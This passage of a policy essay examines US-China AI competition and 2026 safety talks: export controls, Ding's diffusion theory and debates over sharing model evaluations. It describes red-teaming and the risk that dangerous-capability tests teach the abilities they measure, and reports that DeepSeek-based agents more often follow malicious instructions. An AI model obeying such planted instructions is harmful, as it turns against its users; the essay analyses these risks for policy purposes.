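By then the rules had become an odd mixture. Washington was licensing sales to China of some of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H800. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres in other countries without importing chips. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule against this on 15 November (BIS,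 2026).

The rule took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need one too, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The same rule formally scrapped most of a Biden-era scheme that the Trump administration had declined to enforce, including its licensing controls on some models' weights.

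Allen's own reasoning leads to roughly the same conclusion. In his March 2025 report and two testimonies, he calls for better control of goods and more money and staff for BIS, but he does not propose limiting joint papers or university partnerships. He comes closest when he discusses the know-how that makers of chipmaking machines passed to their Chinese customers. His sources told him that before October 2022 this sometimes included contract research on advanced chips.

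Allen's March 2025 CSIS report does contain evidence of leaks in AI research. He thinks it very likely that DeepSeek used distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of another, because its early models often told users that they were ChatGPT. A model can also learn to say this from the many ChatGPT answers on the web, so the evidence is weaker than Allen suggests. He cites a press report that Liang visited San Francisco in mid-2024 and met researchers he knew, some from OpenAI. He also quotes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who believes that the ideas behind OpenAI's first reasoning model probably leaked through party conversations and other channels, but neither the press report nor the quote establishes what Liang learned.

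If Hendrycks is right, know-how crosses the border through personal contact, as supporters of restriction say. But none of these routes involves a joint paper, and Allen doubts that anyone can close them. He concludes that the American advantage is moving from "a secret that one keeps" to "an asset that one controls", meaning data centres full of chips. Sheehan defends joint papers on similar grounds, since both men think methods spread whatever Washington does.

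### Ding on invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* offers a reason to think DeepSeek's success mattered less than Washington supposed. The book came out in 2024, before R1, so it cannot explain how DeepSeek succeeded.

Ding starts from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well with other inventions. Such a technology takes decades to raise productivity, because businesses have to reorganise around it. Most of the benefit therefore goes to the country that spreads the technology through its whole economy, rather than the one that invents it or dominates the most glamorous new industry. This requires a broad supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a factory or an insurance office, so Ding puts most weight on the schools and training that produce them. Over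 time, the country that spreads the technology best becomes more productive than its rivals and gains power over them.

Japan is his test case. In the 1980s Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and other new industries, and by the usual theory Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it did not. Computers spread faster and more widely through American business, helped by the growth of computer science degrees, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

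Ding thinks China shares some of Japan's weakness. China looks strong on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but he finds a persistent American lead in training software engineers, in how many businesses adopt new technology and in how well the economy absorbs computing and communications. He concludes from this that the United States is better placed to spread AI through its economy. He advises it to train more engineers, and approves of the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 if the government carries them out in full. He thinks policymakers worry too much about cutting-edge inventions leaking to China, and he calls shutting out Chinese students self-destructive because they add to America's supply of AI engineers.

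The theory is about whole economies and bears only indirectly on joint research. If Ding is right, the leak of one clever method matters less than Washington fears, which helps the case for engagement. But the theory can also count against some ties. It implies that the engineers who passed through Microsoft's Beijing lab were worth far more to China than ResNet was, so someone who accepts it could oppose a training programme in China but not a joint paper. It also suggests that DeepSeek's method for training R1 may matter less than its decision to give the model away, since businesses can adopt cheap, open models more easily. That applies in both countries, and Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups now build on Chinese open models.

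*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews in the journal *Asia Policy*, with a response from Ding. Daniel Drezner of Tufts University accepts much of Ding's history but doubts that it is useful to governments. He says nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and no politician plans for benefits that are decades away. Ding answers that researchers can make a reasonable guess by counting how many different fields mention a technology in their patents. He adds that his job was to find out how technology makes countries powerful, and that politicians are responsible for acting on the answer.

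David Kang of the University of Southern California thinks Ding misreads Japan, which had far fewer people than the United States and so could hardly have matched its total output. China has four times as many people as the United States and could match it with only a quarter of its output per person. Ding responds that he measures power by economic size and efficiency together, and that Japan's GDP reached 71 percent of America's at its peak, against about 65 percent for China today. These figures show that Japan was a serious rival, but they don't fully answer Kang's objection, because a country with half of America's population needs twice its output per person to catch up, however well it spreads computers through its economy.

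Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, point out that Ding never specifies which kinds of schools and training are effective. Ding admits this and suggests that decentralised systems may adapt faster. Victor Seow, a historian at Harvard, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. That is a fair question about any ranking that puts China behind.

Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be an exception to the pattern, because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Ding's theory depends on a large supply of trained people to put a new technology to use. If AI systems can do much of that engineering themselves, a shortage of engineers matters less, and America's advantage over China shrinks. Ding's response does not address the question.

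## Talks on AI safety: what rivals could share and what they should withhold

American and Chinese officials began talking about AI safety in 2026, even as both governments tightened their rules on technology and research. An American who explains how to test a model for dangerous abilities may prevent an accident that would hurt both countries, but she may also teach her Chinese counterpart something about building such a model.

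### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments had held talks on AI safety once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Scott Singer, a fellow at Carnegie, thinks the meeting achieved little. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the Chinese AI safety newsletter aisafetychina, credits the meeting with the agreement later that year to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but its only evidence is that the agreement followed the meeting.

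President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese announcement gave no agenda or format, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said an aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors".

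The first exchange took place during trade talks in September, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents related to national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which both governments published lists of results.

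China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI. They say the two governments will hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the same dialogue and channel, and said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's list still uses "AI". Berkowitz points out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

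On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC in an interview that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

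Trump has shown little interest in AI rules. Before the September summit he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen he rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A treaty with inspections therefore looks very unlikely for now.

### AI safety in parallel

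In July, Sheehan set out a modest plan for the talks, which he calls "AI safety in parallel" (Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*). Each country would work on safety for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and would make the most important decisions at home. They would share warnings of new threats and methods of testing for them, through government talks or, on less sensitive subjects, through Track II dialogues between non-governmental experts. He does not think the talks need a treaty and would treat any binding agreement as a bonus.

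Sheehan expects two benefits. Better safety methods in both countries would make a cross-border AI catastrophe less likely, and each government would know more about the other's precautions. Without that knowledge, he argues, leaders will assume that the other side has given up on safety in order to win.

The United States has more experience with technical safety research, but China has spent four years registering and testing AI models by law, and Sheehan thinks it did so without slowing its companies dramatically. He would study how Chinese regulators do this work without copying their rules, many of which conflict with free speech.

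Sheehan decides what to share by weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If it would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want "even our adversaries" to adopt it, because a rival's safer model also poses less risk to Americans. Where a direct technical exchange looks too dangerous, he would have officials discuss general approaches to testing instead.

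The percentages are only an illustration, since nobody can measure whether a model is 25 percent safer. The balance between safety and capability also has to hold for the talks as a whole. If Americans shared ten such techniques and the gains compounded, Chinese models would end up about 22 percent more capable. They would also be much safer, but that can itself be a military advantage, because a model that reliably does what its operator wants is more useful to an army.

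Sheehan's one firm condition is that the United States must not loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. He argues that safety takes constant effort and that a government that makes the effort only as a concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only such a trade, he would walk away. He would leave chip controls out of the talks, so Allen's case for those controls is not an argument against the talks.

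Singer also rejects "chips for safety", as do MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary that would limit the talks to technical best practices. But Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider looser chip controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Chips will be hard to keep out of the talks in practice, because looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September, as Roytburg reported, and the officials who opened the AI talks were in New York to negotiate on trade.

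Singer wrote just before the Beijing summit that 2026 was a much better time for talks than 2024. American models had begun to find security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to catch up soon. China had also started to take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. This is good evidence that some Chinese researchers now understand the problem, but weaker evidence about the officials who run the talks, and officials were the difficulty in Geneva.

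### When a test teaches the ability

Singer and Sheehan both want the talks to start with testing, where a leak is most likely. To find out whether a model could help somebody design a pathogen, testers need hard questions, expert answers and prompts that bring out the model's best performance, since a model that fails with a weak prompt might still be dangerous. A developer who wanted a model with that ability could train it on the answers, copy the prompts and use the score to measure progress.

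Testing has already helped developers improve a harmless ability. Testers found that models did better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers now build that instruction into their reasoning models. The example comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 22 researchers, including Singer. They compare four areas of safety research by asking whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm.

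They judge two of the areas, verification and protocols, less risky. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Such a check need not improve the model, though inspectors might learn how a data centre is protected, and a partner might hide a flaw in a jointly built tool so that it could cheat later. Protocols are written procedures, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak.

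Infrastructure and evaluations are harder areas for cooperation. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research, which a partner could tamper with or turn to other uses. Evaluations are the tests themselves. Bucknall and colleagues do not rank the areas within each pair. They based their judgements on reasoning from examples, not on measuring leaks.

Sheehan and Singer would begin in one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues rank as riskier. This doesn't contradict the ranking, because the paper compares risks without weighing benefits, and a risky exchange may still be worth having. Bucknall and colleagues suggest lowering the risk by sticking to milder subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. But Singer wants to talk about the most extreme dangers, where the tests are most sensitive.

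Singer wants the two sides to share how they organise a test but withhold what goes into it. They could discuss how to run a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the fault. They should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive information, or any specialist biology they feed into a model. He wants American AI companies to help officials decide what to share, while officials keep the companies' own interests in mind. The 2023 test for joint papers, which Sheehan helped to write, similarly distinguished a published result from the know-how behind it.

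During the Cold War, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues take this precedent from *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 article by Jeffrey Ding. Both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accidental explosion, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The case shows that a country can sensibly make its enemy's weapons safer. It is a better guide to sharing protocols than to sharing tests, because a good test of an AI model's biological ability contains some of the biology.

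The incident channel could have the same problem. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, according to aisafetychina. If a Chinese company's system broke into an American bank by mistake, Beijing could use the channel to say so. Washington would want proof, and the most convincing proof might be a record of how the system got in, which would also show how to repeat the break-in.

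### Where the two countries' policies agree

Ding has also worked on what the two sides might discuss. He and seven others wrote *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). They collected 44 policy and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, read them in the original languages, and graded the agreement on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

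The two countries agreed strongly on the risks that AI systems are unreliable and that users are told too little about how the systems work. Both also favoured using AI to improve safety and consulting a wide range of people about it. Agreement was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and adversarial testing, which matter most to Singer, and weak on privacy, liability and what companies must disclose.

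American and Chinese officials could agree to "test for chemical risks" and then run quite different tests. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it classed the subject as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, and checked whether a chatbot would say something illegal. Under American policy, the question was whether the model would make a weapon easier to build than it would be with an ordinary internet search.

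The findings are also dated. Of the study's 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, but see continuity in Washington's willingness to negotiate with Beijing on critical matters. The study is now a better guide to what Chinese officials might discuss than to what American officials would.

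### What the sceptics say

In a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington titled *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little agreement from the September summit. In *Red Lines*, from CNAS, Remler (2026) raises a more basic objection about what China means by safety. He argues that Chinese AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense" and serves political control. Chinese rules require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values", and a government safety framework from 2025 lists challenges to the social order among its risks. Remler thinks Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined when it speaks to foreigners in order to hide what the term means at home.

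Sheehan accepts part of this. He writes that China's early rules were about controlling information online, but that regulators have since used the same tools to label AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and begin to set safeguards for AI agents. The hazardous-chemicals test partly supports both men. Its category comes from censorship, as Remler would expect, but a regulator who already examines models for forbidden content has the staff and legal power to examine them for more serious dangers.

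Remler also stresses that Chinese law requires every organisation and citizen to help the intelligence services. In 2021, Stoff and Tiffert made a similar point about joint research. Americans should therefore assume that whatever they tell a Chinese scientist can reach the army. Sheehan's test, which is whether Americans would want an adversary to have a given technique, already allows for this.

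*Red Lines* makes six recommendations, including faster American tests of Chinese models and monthly meetings with allies. None of the six is to talk to Beijing, but Remler and his colleague Jacob Stokes urged Trump to discuss military AI with Xi, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). They thought the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military innovation.

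Some of Remler's evidence even supports Sheehan's case. He reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, and that anyone can download such models. He wants Washington to judge Chinese systems by what they can do and worry less about how far they trail American ones. On that view, Americans would benefit considerably from safer Chinese models, even if the Chinese developers gain something too.

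Another worry is that Chinese officials will lie. Sheehan replies that the talks do not depend on trust. Americans need not believe officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but in a long conversation they can often tell whether those officials have thought about the problem and worked on safeguards. He admits that this does not guarantee the officials will act. Former American officials make a related case in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), saying that talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably learn similar things about the United States.

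Talks on AI safety work only if the participants know the subject. An American engineer can learn far more in an hour from someone who tests models in Shanghai than from a diplomat who has come to discuss chips. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want each government to send technical experts alongside its senior officials.
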